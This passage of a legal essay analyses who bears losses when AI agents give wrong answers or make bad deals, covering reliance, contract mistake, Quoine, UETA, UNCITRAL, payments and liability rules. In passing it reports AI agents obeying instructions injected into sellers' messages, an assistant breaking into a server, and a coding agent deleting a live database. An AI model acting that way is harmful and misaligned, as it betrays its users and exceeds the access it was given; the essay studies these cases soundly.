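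Excusing operators because everyone knows AI makes mistakes would also reward them for having unreliable agents. The worse an agent's reputation, the less reasonable it is to believe it, and the fewer of its errors the operator pays for. An operator that improved its agent would take on a larger share of the remaining losses. Courts can avoid this by looking at what the operator led customers to expect. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer service chatbots, cites the company's branding, the chatbot's official role and its conversational assurances as reasons a customer might not think to check its facts. An operator that wants customers to use its agent in place of a clerk should not be able to say afterwards that it was unreasonable to believe the agent. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, cites a similar comparison by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data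 scientist Nathan Sanders, who note that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries if it had hired human writers to produce them.

### If every answer carries a warning

Suppose the travel agency prints "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. One can reasonably argue that customers should then rely on the agent at their own risk, because they have been warned and can read the fare conditions or phone a clerk if they need certainty. If the agency could not limit its liability this way, it might charge more or not offer the agent at all.

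However, the warning costs almost nothing to print. If it gave complete protection, nearly every operator would use it, and the reliance standard would become a rule of no liability. The agency would then have no legal reason to buy the automated check. The warning also wouldn't help customers find the 2,000 false answers, because it would appear under all 100,000. If the fare conditions take $5 worth of time to read, customers would lose more by heeding the warning than by ignoring it.

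The objection is weaker where checking is easy. If reading the conditions takes only 50 cents' worth of time, a warning that made everyone read them would be worth more than the automated check. But people who see the same warning in every app will probably stop noticing it.

Some operators might also choose not to post a warning. A travel agency with a good AI agent could advertise that it stands by every answer, and customers who worry about errors might pay extra for that. But they would first have to compare warnings when choosing an agency, and few people are likely to do that over an expected loss of $4.

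None of the courts had to decide whether a general warning is enough. Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but did not give the tribunal a copy, so Rivers rejected that defense for lack of proof. Another participant in the Daly email thread wondered whether such terms would have held up against a consumer. The Munich court mentioned that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, but did not say what difference a hint would have made. The Hangzhou court counted warnings in the company's favor, but it also examined what the company had done to improve accuracy. CTILS reports that the court expected warnings to be easy for users to see, and expected a specific caution at the right moment when a question involves personal safety or property.

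That last requirement suggests a better rule, which is to weigh a warning by how much it helps customers decide what to check. Suppose the travel agency's agent flags 5,000 of its answers as unconfirmed and links each to the relevant fare condition, and 1,500 of the 2,000 errors are among them. Even at $5 a check, customers can check all the flagged answers for $25,000 and avoid $300,000 in losses. A customer who ignored such a flag would have a weak claim, while one who believed a false answer that wasn't flagged would have a strong claim despite any general warning at the bottom of the screen. This rule works only if flagged answers are more likely to be wrong than unflagged ones.

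### What the agency spends under this standard

How the standard affects the agency's spending on checks depends on the share of losses for which it has to pay. Let s be the share of losses on which customers reasonably relied, and assume that everyone entitled to compensation claims it. Without checks, the agency pays s × $400,000. With the automated check, it pays $100,000 for the check and s × $200,000 in compensation. The check saves it money only if

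s × $200,000 > $100,000

or in other words if s is more than one half. If some customers do not claim, the threshold is higher. With claims from only 70% of those entitled, for example, s must exceed about 71%. The standard may itself discourage claims, because a customer who wants her $200 back has to be ready to defend her own behavior.

The tort of negligent misrepresentation gives a different threshold, because the operator can also avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care. If courts accept the automated check as reasonable care, an agency that buys it owes nothing for the 1,000 errors that remain. The agency therefore buys the check if its $100,000 cost is less than s × $400,000, that is, if s is more than one quarter. This gives the agency more reason to buy the check, but customers bear the remaining $200,000 of losses, even on answers they had good reason to believe.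 The rule also assumes that courts know which precautions to require, a question the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not discuss.

An agency with a low s skips the check, and whether that matters depends on the customers. Suppose fare conditions are either long, costing $5 to read, or short, costing 50 cents, and that errors are equally common in both. Relying on the agent is reasonable only when the conditions are long. The table shows the yearly total of checking costs, customers' reading time and losses from errors under a pure reliance standard.

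| Share of customers with long conditions (s) | Does the agency buy the automated check? | Total if customers read short conditions | Total if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | $240,000 | $300,000 |
| 40% | No | $190,000 | $400,000 |

If the agency had to compensate everyone, including customers who could easily have checked, it would buy the automated check in both cases. Customers would have no financial reason to read anything, and the total would be $300,000. The reliance standard can therefore produce a considerably lower total. When s is 40% and customers read short conditions, the agency is right to skip the automated check, which would cost $100,000 and prevent only $80,000 of the remaining losses. But if customers read nothing, the total is $100,000 higher than with full compensation. With these figures, the reliance standard produces the lower total when at least 48%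 of the customers with short conditions read them.

Few consumers know the legal standard when they ask a chatbot about a fare, so it probably has little effect on how often they check the answer. Even if the law promises full compensation, they have some reason to check, because claiming compensation is a nuisance. Moffatt waited almost 15 months from the first refund request to the tribunal's decision. A business that buys hundreds of tickets a year is more likely to know the rules and train its staff to follow them. The argument that requiring reasonable reliance encourages customers to check is therefore stronger for business customers than for consumers like Moffatt.

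## When should an operator be held to a bad or unauthorized deal?

The tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the chatbot's answer as a careless statement and awarded compensation. When an AI agent sells a ticket or books a room, the counterparty can go further and ask a court to enforce the deal. A hotel that sues for the price of forty rooms does not have to prove that the travel agency was careless. The agency has to show why the contract does not bind it, and contract law allows only a few reasons.

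### How software makes a contract

Courts have long held that a machine or program can supply the offer or acceptance a contract needs, even when no person knows about the deal. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning explained that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the driver accepts by paying. In 2007 the English High Court extended this reasoning to software that priced and issued insurance policies automatically. The insurers had set the criteria in advance, and each policy bound them even before they knew of it. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied the same approach to contracts made by two programs.

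Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar rule in July 2024 as part of its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which has no force until a country enacts it.

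Article 7 of the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. UNCITRAL's guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. An unexpected result alone is not a reason to deny attribution. If the travel agency's agent books a room, the booking is therefore the agency's, even if the agent runs on another company's servers. Attribution identifies the agency as the party to the deal, but does not determine whether the agency can get out of it.

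### Permission that the counterparty can see

Whether a human agent's deal binds the principal depends first on authority, the agent's power to commit the principal. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2004) sets out the grounds on which American common law holds a principal to its agent's deals. The simplest is actual authority, the permission the principal really gave. It may be express, or the agent may infer it from the job, as when a store's general manager hires clerks without special instruction. A deal within actual authority binds the principal even if it is a poor one. The travel agency that let its agent pay up to $200 a night must therefore pay the $195 the agent agreed to.

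Under the rule of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by a deal it never permitted if its own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent could make the deal. In one case, a buyer's agent bought cotton at 40 cents a pound in 1863, although his principal had told him to average 30. Most of the cotton burned before anyone could load it onto a boat. The US Supreme Court made the principal pay because the seller had no practical way to find out about the limit. A hotel that takes a booking from an AI agent likewise can't see a spending limit in the agent's instructions.

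The reasonable belief has to come from something the principal did. If the travel agency's agent tells a customer that it has special permission to give 99% discounts, that claim alone doesn't establish that it does. The customer can rely on the agency's decision to put the agent on its website and let it take payments. That decision is good evidence that the agent is authorized to sell at ordinary prices and give ordinary discounts, but poor evidence that it is authorized to give a discount that no travel agency gives.

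An operator can also be held to deals made after it has withdrawn its agent's permission. In an example that Rasmusen takes from a standard summary of agency law, a business dismisses its sales agent without telling anyone, and he keeps selling. Customers who knew he had the job can still hold the business to his contracts, but a buyer who relied only on his claim to have it cannot. Similarly, if the agency withdraws its agent's permission to give group discounts but leaves last year's group offer online, it will probably have to honor the discounts.

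Silence can have a similar effect. In a 1927 case, the secretary of a club ordered restaurant supplies without permission. The club had to pay because it had regularly received copies of the bills and ignored them. An operator that gets a confirmation email for every purchase and never reads them is in much the same position. The legal ground is estoppel, which Rasmusen says lets the seller recover only what it lost by relying on the deal, not the profit it expected.

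### Who could have avoided the mistake?

There are two economic reasons to hold operators to deals they regret. One is that they could otherwise keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. Suppose the travel agency's agent books forty rooms at $150 a night, and the market price is equally likely to rise to $180 or fall to $120 before the conference. If the agency could cancel by claiming its agent had made a mistake, it would keep the rooms if the price rose, and cancel and save $1,200 a night if the price fell. The right to cancel is worth $600 a night on average, at the hotel's expense. Hotels would then charge agents more or refuse to deal with them, which would also hurt operators that never meant to cheat.

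The other reason applies even when everybody knows that the mistake is genuine. In Rasmusen's model, a principal wants a good worth V<sub>p</sub> to it, which costs the seller V<sub>t</sub> to supply. Using an agent costs c<sub>a</sub>. With probability f the agent orders the wrong good, which is worth X less to the principal. The principal can reduce f by spending c<sub>p</sub> on care, and the seller can reduce it by spending c<sub>t</sub>. Together the two sides gain

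(V<sub>p</sub> − V<sub>t</sub>) − f(c<sub>p</sub>, c<sub>t</sub>)X − c<sub>a</sub> − c<sub>p</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>

The best rule would lead both sides to spend the amounts on care that maximize this total. Enforcing every deal fails because sellers then have no reason to be careful, and cancelling every mistaken deal leaves the principal with no reason to be careful. Splitting the loss gives both sides some incentive, but not enough. A court could do better by measuring how careful each side was, but contract law does not usually work that way. Rasmusen therefore falls back on a rule of thumb from tort law, which puts the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the mistake more cheaply.

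Suppose the travel agency's agent makes 1,000 hotel bookings a year and gets the date wrong in 20 of them, wasting $150 each time. For $1,000 a year, the agency could add a check that catches 15 of these errors and saves $2,250. If the hotels instead phoned to confirm every booking at $5 a call, they would spend $5,000 to prevent $3,000 of losses. The agency should bear the loss, because it will then buy the check. But suppose a hotel manager has been discussing 40 rooms with the agency and receives an order for 400. One phone call could save $54,000 on the 360 extra rooms, so in this case the hotel can prevent the loss more cheaply than the agency can.

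Rasmusen thinks the principal can usually prevent a bad or unauthorized deal at lower cost than the other party, because it chooses, instructs and monitors the agent and can spread the cost of testing over many deals. The other party's main advantage is that it is present when the deal is made, which helps it notice gross errors. This rule is rough, but it fits most of the case law.

The model was about people, and software changes how easily each side can prevent a bad deal. An agency cannot stop a clerk from naming a price, but it can have its booking system reject any sale below $150, whatever the AI agent has offered. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that such controls may restrain software better than law restrains human agents. If so, the operator should bear the loss in more cases than it would for a clerk. But counterparties can use software too,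 and a program can compare a strange offer with the market price much faster than a hotel manager can make a phone call.

### A $200 tour for $180, then for $2

Suppose the travel agency sells a day tour for $200 and has told its agent never to give discounts. The agent sells one place for $180 and another for $2. Both sales break the instruction, but a customer can see that something is wrong only with the $2 price.

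A 10% discount is common. If the agency's staff give 500 a year on purpose and the agent gives 10 by mistake, checking every discount would take 510 phone calls. At $5 each, customers would spend $2,550 to find errors that cost the agency $200. The customer who paid $180 should therefore keep her tour. But nobody sells a $200 tour for $2 on purpose, except perhaps in an advertised promotion, so one call about that price would almost certainly uncover a $198 mistake.

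A wrong price wastes less than a wrong booking. The customer gains the $198 the agency loses, whereas an empty hotel room benefits no one. A wrong price still causes some waste if people spend time hunting for pricing glitches, or if someone takes a tour that costs $120 to run but is worth only $50 to her. Some operators choose to absorb such losses. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who honored the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

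An agency that does not want to honor the $2 sale can argue that the agent lacked apparent authority, because no sensible customer would believe that the agent could sell at that price. It can also plead unilateral mistake, which releases a party from a contract if the other side knew of that party's mistake or, in some circumstances, should have known.

Singapore has two versions of this rule. At common law, the contract is void, as if it had never existed, if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term such as the price and the other side actually knew it. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing. Equity is a body of rules that courts developed to soften the common law. In equity, the contract is voidable, meaning it stands until a court sets it aside, if the other side should have known about the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. In 2005, the Singapore court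 applied the common law version against six people who had ordered 1,606 laser printers at 66 Singapore dollars each. The correct price was 3,854 dollars, and the court found that the buyers knew there had been a mistake.

At common law, the mistake must concern a term of the contract, a requirement that helped decide *Quoine*. If a data feed wrongly shows that a tour is half empty and the agent sells places at $100 as a result, the agency is mistaken about its bookings but not about the price it offered, so the sale would probably stand.

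### The trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine was also the main trader on its own cryptocurrency exchange. Its pricing program copied prices from other exchanges and placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to its price data and stopped placing orders for trades between Ethereum and Bitcoin. No warning appeared because the alert for such failures was switched off.

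By April 19 few orders were left. The exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed Ethereum from Quoine as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price on offer. The best remaining offers came from B2C2, whose trading program also lacked market data. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written the program to use a price of 10 Bitcoin per Ethereum when that happened, while the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 Bitcoin.

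Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine was not a party to the trades, and under its agreement with users, filled orders were irreversible. In a risk statement on its website, Quoine said that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found that this gave it no contractual right to do so. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because its two customers had been mistaken about the price.

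Four of the five judges rejected this. They held that the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the trades. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so the majority judged what B2C2 knew by what its programmer, Boonen, knew. The test was whether he knew, or should have known, that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he meant to take advantage of it. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trade would also count. A trader who discovers a fault and leaves his program running to profit from it could therefore lose the deal.

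Boonen passed this test. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it from "a very high number" to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and had not considered in detail how that might happen.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it artificial to judge a trade by what a programmer had foreseen months earlier. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have seen the trades as anything but the result of a fundamental error. Boonen's own reaction made this easy to answer, because at 6:15 the next morning he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would do any harm beyond taking away B2C2's windfall. Mance would have made the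 trades voidable, so that a court could still protect an innocent third party who had bought the Bitcoin in the meantime.

The majority's best reply was that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, so a court that reviewed the bargain afterwards would give one of them a protection it had never negotiated. Certainty also matters to traders because they may commit themselves to further deals within seconds. Mance answered that people can nearly always protect themselves against mistakes by contract, and that the law offers relief because they often fail to.

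Rasmusen's principle does not clearly favor either side. Quoine could have prevented the trades by updating one program or leaving an alert on. But B2C2 might also have prevented them with a simple rule to stop trading when its price was far from those on the 15 exchanges it was connected to. The majority's test gives programmers little reason to add such a rule, because the less Boonen had thought about other people's errors, the safer his position was, unless a court decided that he should have known better.

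### Choices that nobody programmed

The majority tied its test to deterministic programs, but an agent built on a large language model is different. Suppose a shopper tells her AI agent to find something fun for Saturday, and it buys the $2 tour. The developer that trained the model had no view about tours, and the shopper did not know the offer existed. If a court looked for a programmer who had planned to exploit pricing errors, it would find nobody, and the travel agency would have to honor the sale. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for cases where a computer could be said to "have a mind of its own".

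A court could look at the agent's records instead. Suppose the log of the agent's reasoning contains the words "probably a pricing error, so book before they correct it". What a human agent knows usually counts as the principal's knowledge, and a judge might apply the same rule here. The result would then depend on whether the log existed and whether it accurately showed why the agent bought the tour. Operators could improve their legal position by keeping fewer records, which would make every other kind of error harder to investigate.

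Mance's test suits AI agents better because a judge can decide that $2 is absurd for a $200 tour without knowing how either side's agent works. The test is less useful when there is no ordinary price to compare with. If the agency's agent agrees to pay 20% too much for forty conference rooms, a reasonable hotel would think it had negotiated well, not that the agent had malfunctioned. Since the hotel could not have noticed the mistake, it seems right that the agency should pay.

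When a trader uses an AI agent, it is less clear what a reasonable trader should notice. A tourist may not know that a certain tour normally costs $200, but her agent can look up ten competitors' prices before it pays. If courts expect buyers to know whatever their agents could easily have checked, operators whose agents make pricing errors will win more cases and have less reason to prevent those errors. If courts expect only what the tourist herself would have known, she can profit from a mistake that her agent could easily have caught.

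### Rules written for machines

Legislators have mostly left such errors to the general law of mistake. Section 10 of UETA makes two exceptions. If the parties agreed on a security procedure to detect errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid being bound by an error the procedure would have caught. An individual dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can also undo her own mistake, such as ordering ten tickets instead of one, but only if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also report the mistake promptly, follow any reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it.

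The second exception protects people who make mistakes when dealing with machines, so it does not help the travel agency when its own machine makes the mistake. It probably does not help a shopper whose AI agent orders ten tickets either, because the section covers an error "made by the individual".

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, which countries may leave out, addresses the problem more directly. It covers unexpected actions by an automated system. The counterparty cannot rely on such an action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew or should have known that the operator did not expect it. UNCITRAL wrote the article mainly for AI systems, but it also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders. The parties can agree on a different rule. For example, an exchange might make all trades final.

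IMDA's working group left open who should bear a loss when an agent does something unforeseeable although everyone took precautions. For contracts, Article 8 fairly clearly places the loss on the operator unless the counterparty should have noticed. But its first condition, that the operator could not reasonably have expected the agent's action, may cause difficulty. Any business that uses a language model knows that the model sometimes produces nonsense, so a customer could argue that the agency should have expected an occasional absurd price. According to UNCITRAL's guide, information about a system's design can be relevant to what the operator should have expected. If courts give such information much weight, an operator that has studied its agent's failures may find it harder to cancel a sale than one that has not. It would be better to ask whether the operator should have expected this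 particular sale than whether it knew that its agent was imperfect.

The table applies these rules to the shopper whose AI agent buys the $200 tour for $2. If the price were $180 instead, the sale would almost certainly stand under every rule.

| Rule | What decides whether the travel agency can cancel | Likely result at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* majority, if courts extend it to AI agents | Whether someone set up the buyer's agent to exploit pricing errors | The sale stands unless someone did |
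| *Quoine* dissent | Whether any reasonable trader who knew the facts would see a fundamental error | The agency can cancel |
| UETA, section 10 | The state's ordinary law of mistake | Depends on the state and on what the buyer knew |
| UNCITRAL, Article 8 | Whether the agency could not have expected the sale and the buyer should have known that | The agency can probably cancel |

Consumers who use their own agents may need more protection than a travel agency does. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for law reform, has written model rules for these consumers. Its members adopted the rules, which are not legislation, on April 15, 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). Article 22 limits when a digital assistant's actions count as the consumer's own, and Article 6 deals with assistants that wait for the consumer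 to confirm a purchase or give her a chance to object.

Sellers may find this unfair. At an event covered in the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, a commentator named Tang worried about traders who have to deal with unpredictable assistants. Tang also doubted that the rules depart from agency law, although they describe assistants as tools. The fairness objection is strongest for small errors. If a consumer's assistant orders a blue suitcase instead of a black one, the shop cannot know about the mistake before it pays to pack and ship the suitcase. An order for a thousand pizzas, an example that worries some of the scholars Desai and Riedl discuss, is different because the restaurant can phone to check before it starts cooking. A confirmation step may suit both sides, since the consumer can check her order in a few seconds and the shop gets a sale it can rely on.

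### When the agent pays without asking

Contract law determines whether a purchase is binding, but a consumer who finds an unwanted charge will usually complain to her bank first. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's shopping agent to find cheap eggs. The agent bought a dozen for $31, including delivery. The shop had no reason to suspect that Fowler had not approved the order.

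American law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but use counts as unauthorized only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A debit card payment or bank transfer is generally not unauthorized if the consumer gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use the card or login. These rules are written for payments made by a person, and it is unclear how they apply to payments made by software.

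A case from the 1970s suggests that a consumer may have to pay when her AI agent exceeds its spending limit. Robert Martin lent his American Express card to a business associate and, by his account, allowed him to spend up to $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama court held that this was not unauthorized use, because Martin had handed over the card voluntarily, so the $50 cap on liability did not protect him. A consumer who gives an AI agent her card number and a spending limit seems to be in much the same position. She would have a better argument if a thief had taken control of the agent, since she never gave the thief permission to use her card.

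In the European Union, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, and banks must normally refund unauthorized payments. The outcome of a dispute would depend on whether a consumer who lets an agent use her card has consented to each purchase it makes. Even if the bank refunds her, the shop can still claim the price if the contract is valid.

The card networks have focused on making the consumer's permission easier to prove. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a system that gives an AI agent a token in place of the card number and lets the consumer limit what the agent spends. Google followed in September 2025 with a payment protocol in which the consumer digitally signs a "mandate" that describes what the agent may buy.

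This could change who should bear the loss. The cotton seller could not see the buyer's 30-cent limit, but a shop that receives a signed mandate for $20 of groceries can see that a $31 order exceeds it. The shop would then struggle to claim that the agent appeared to have permission. Checking the limit would take the shop almost no effort, so Rasmusen's principle would also put the loss on the shop. If the mandate is only to "buy groceries", the consumer is in the same position as Martin.

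### What agents get wrong when they trade

Experiments with trading agents show that a counterparty could catch some of their errors. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain over consumer goods, with a budget for each buyer agent. Some buyers agreed to prices above their budgets, and some paid more than the listed retail price. An honest seller cannot see a buyer's budget, so it should be able to enforce a deal that exceeds that budget. But the seller knows its own list price, and a buyer that insists on paying more has almost certainly made a mistake.

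Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses such as restaurants, talked to the businesses' agents and paid them. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. Replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering something better. This error is costly for customers, but a restaurant that wins an order cannot know that a better offer arrived a minute later. Contract law does not let the customer cancel such a deal, and it is hard to see how it could without making every purchase uncertain.

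The same researchers also had businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. When a business put instructions to the customer's model in its messages, agents running on GPT-4o and on two small open-weight models sent all their payments to that business. Some other models resisted much better, and all the models tested are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how often current agents would fail. But they show why a rule based on what the counterparty noticed has to cover manipulation. A seller that wrote the instructions knows that the customer did not freely choose it, so no court should let it keep the money.

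Anthropic ran a less controlled test in 2025, when it let its model Claude manage a small shop in the company's office. According to reports that Desai and Riedl cite, customers persuaded the agent to sell goods at a loss, and it turned down an offer to buy at a 567% markup. It also stocked up on tungsten cubes, though the shop was meant to sell snacks and drinks. The refused offer led to no contract, and the cube supplier had no reason to question the order. The sales at a loss are harder to judge. A customer who asks for a discount and gets one does not know what the shop paid for the goods, and human shopkeepers give in to persuasion too. The shop should have to honor the sale unless the price was absurd or the customer lied to get it.

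## Should an operator pay for every error, however careful it was?

An operator usually has to honor its agent's deals even if it tested the agent well and watched it closely. Under strict liability, the operator would also have to compensate people for losses caused by the agent's errors, however careful it had been. If the travel agency's agent wrongly told a customer that her ticket was refundable, the agency would owe her $200 even if it proved that it had installed the automated check.

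The law already makes some people pay without proof that they were careless. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, manufacturers for their defective products, and companies that blast rock for the damage to nearby houses. The victim still has to prove something else in each case, and what that is determines whether a customer who lost $200 would recover anything.

### Treating the agent like an employee

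Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. The victim must prove the wrong, the employment and the connection between them, but not that the employer chose or supervised the employee badly. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that this rule suits AI agents well. She points out that an employer can bear or insure the loss more easily than its employee can, and has more reason to select, train and monitor its staff if it must pay for their wrongs. The rule also protects victims when the employee has no money, as is always the case with an AI agent.

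An employer can escape liability if the employee was pursuing his own purpose, which lawyers call a frolic. Lior thinks AI agents don't go on frolics because they exist only to carry out the tasks people give them, even when they do so wrongly. That fits Alice's assistant, which broke into a server to book the class she wanted. It fits less well when an agent follows instructions that a thief has hidden in a web page, because its actions then serve the thief. The operator might still be liable, but for its own carelessness in leaving card numbers within the agent's reach.

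Employers are also generally not liable for independent contractors, who control how they do their work. A travel agency that rents a finished agent from a provider might argue that the agent is more like a contractor than a clerk. Lior would instead hold liable whoever was most able to affect the agent's actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance. She expects this to be the developer or manufacturer when a kind of agent is new, and more often the operator once its use is widespread. If several companies qualify, she would make each of them liable to the victim for the whole loss.

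The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* raises a more basic problem: an employer pays only if the employee has committed a tort, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court could get around this by imagining a human clerk in the agent's place. Vicarious liability would then make the operator pay however careful it had been itself, but only for errors that a careful clerk would have avoided. A clerk who says that a ticket is refundable without looking at the fare rules is careless. But if the airline changed the rule an hour ago and told nobody, a careful clerk would have given the same wrong answer, so the agency would not be liable. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 errors that remain after the automated check are of this kind. The agency would pay $160,000 for the other 800, and customers would bear the remaining $40,000.

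The imaginary clerk may also be the wrong comparison. An agent can search thousands of fare rules in seconds, so missing an obscure one is less excusable for an agent than for a clerk. The institute objects that comparing AI systems with people can hide such differences, and favors giving AI agents legal duties of their own. Courts could also compare an agent with other agents that do the same work. That standard would rise as the technology improved, but it would be too lenient if most agents ran on a few models that all made the same mistake.

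### Suing over a defective product

In a product liability claim, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm. She normally sues the companies that made or sold it, in this case the provider or the developer. The travel agency would be a likely defendant only if it had built the agent itself.

American courts have not settled whether AI models are products. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, accuses the biggest companies of exploiting this uncertainty. Courts may be moving toward treating them as products, though. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which parents brought claims over the design of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. The court let the claims proceed because the app could count as a product.

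Even if an agent counts as a product, the claimant must show that it was defective. When the alleged defect is in the design, American courts often require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. An agent without the automated check is defective under this test, because the check costs $100,000 a year and prevents $200,000 of harm. An agent with the check probably isn't, because adding human review would cost more than it saved. The 1,000 customers who still get wrong answers would then recover nothing, just as under a negligence rule. American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial loss, so most of these customers would have no claim under it even if the agent were defective.

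A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would put product liability for AI systems into federal law. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a claimant could win without showing an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of incident that a defect ordinarily causes. Operators would mostly not be liable, though a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee mentions liability for those that substantially modify an AI system or intentionally misuse it.

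### What the European directive leaves out

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles that software, including AI, is a product. It applies to software that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* predicts that the directive will make it easier to get compensation when commercial AI software is defective.

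Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defense.

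The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its preamble lists purely financial loss and invasions of privacy among the harms that do not give rise to a claim by themselves. People can claim for money lost as a result of covered damage, such as wages that an injured person could not earn. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data they use for work.

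These limits exclude most of the errors that AI agents make in business. The traveller with the nonrefundable ticket lost only money. PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its live database, is a company and lost business data. The people whose files leaked when Alice's agent broke into the server lost privacy, and some then lost money to identity thieves, but neither loss qualifies. But a family could have a claim if an assistant agent permanently deleted their photographs.

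The usual defendant is again the manufacturer. The directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use, or if it puts its own brand on a product and presents itself as the maker. A travel agency that only uses another company's agent does neither. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Anyone in Europe who loses only money to an agent's error must therefore usually rely on national law or a contract.

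### Tigers and explosives

The strictest rules apply to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting and storing explosives. The victim must prove that the defendant carried on such an activity and that it caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous, but does not need to prove a defect or anyone's wrongdoing. The law has a similar rule for wild animals, which Lior uses as her model for AI. She tells Douglas in an interview in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that a tiger's owner is liable if it gets out and bites someone, whatever precautions the owner took.

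Strict liability suits the owner of a tiger better than the operator of a booking agent. American courts reserve it for activities that are uncommon and that carry a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. Businesses everywhere use customer service agents, and the worst a booking agent usually does is waste money. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold even its developers strictly liable under current law.

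The table shows how a customer with a $200 loss would fare under each rule if the agency had already installed the automated check.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | Who usually pays | Does it cover the $200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | A wrong by the agent in the course of its work | The operator, if courts treat it as the employer | Yes, if a careful clerk would have avoided the error |
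| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | The provider or developer | Usually not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Dangerous activity | An unusually dangerous activity that caused the harm | Whoever carries on the activity | No |

None of these rules is quite the strict liability in Shavell's model, where the victim has to prove only that the agent's error caused her loss. A legislature would probably have to act to make operators liable on those terms.

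### When the agency gives up its agent

If such a law existed and every victim claimed compensation, the travel agency would buy the automated check, just as it would under a negligence rule that required the check. But the two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to use the agent at all.

Suppose the agent saves the agency $250,000 a year on clerks, before the cost of checks and errors. Under negligence, the agency spends $100,000 on the check, owes its customers nothing and keeps $150,000 of the savings. Under strict liability, it also pays $200,000 in compensation, so it loses $50,000 a year by using the agent and goes back to using clerks.

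Whether that is efficient depends on how much customers value an agent that answers at night and never puts them on hold. If they value this at $30,000 a year, the agent's benefits come to $280,000 against costs of $300,000, and the agency is right to give it up. If they value it at $100,000, the benefits are $350,000, and giving up the agent wastes $50,000 a year.

The agency could avoid this waste by charging customers to use the agent. It needs only 50 cents per conversation to break even, and the agent would be worth $1 per conversation to customers. But few people would pay to ask about a fare. If one conversation in ten leads to a sale, the agency could add $5 to each ticket instead, but some customers would then ask its agent for advice and buy from a cheaper competitor. Strict liability therefore works best when an operator can charge the people who benefit from its agent. The agency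 might also limit the agent to easy questions, but customers would then lose its help with harder ones.

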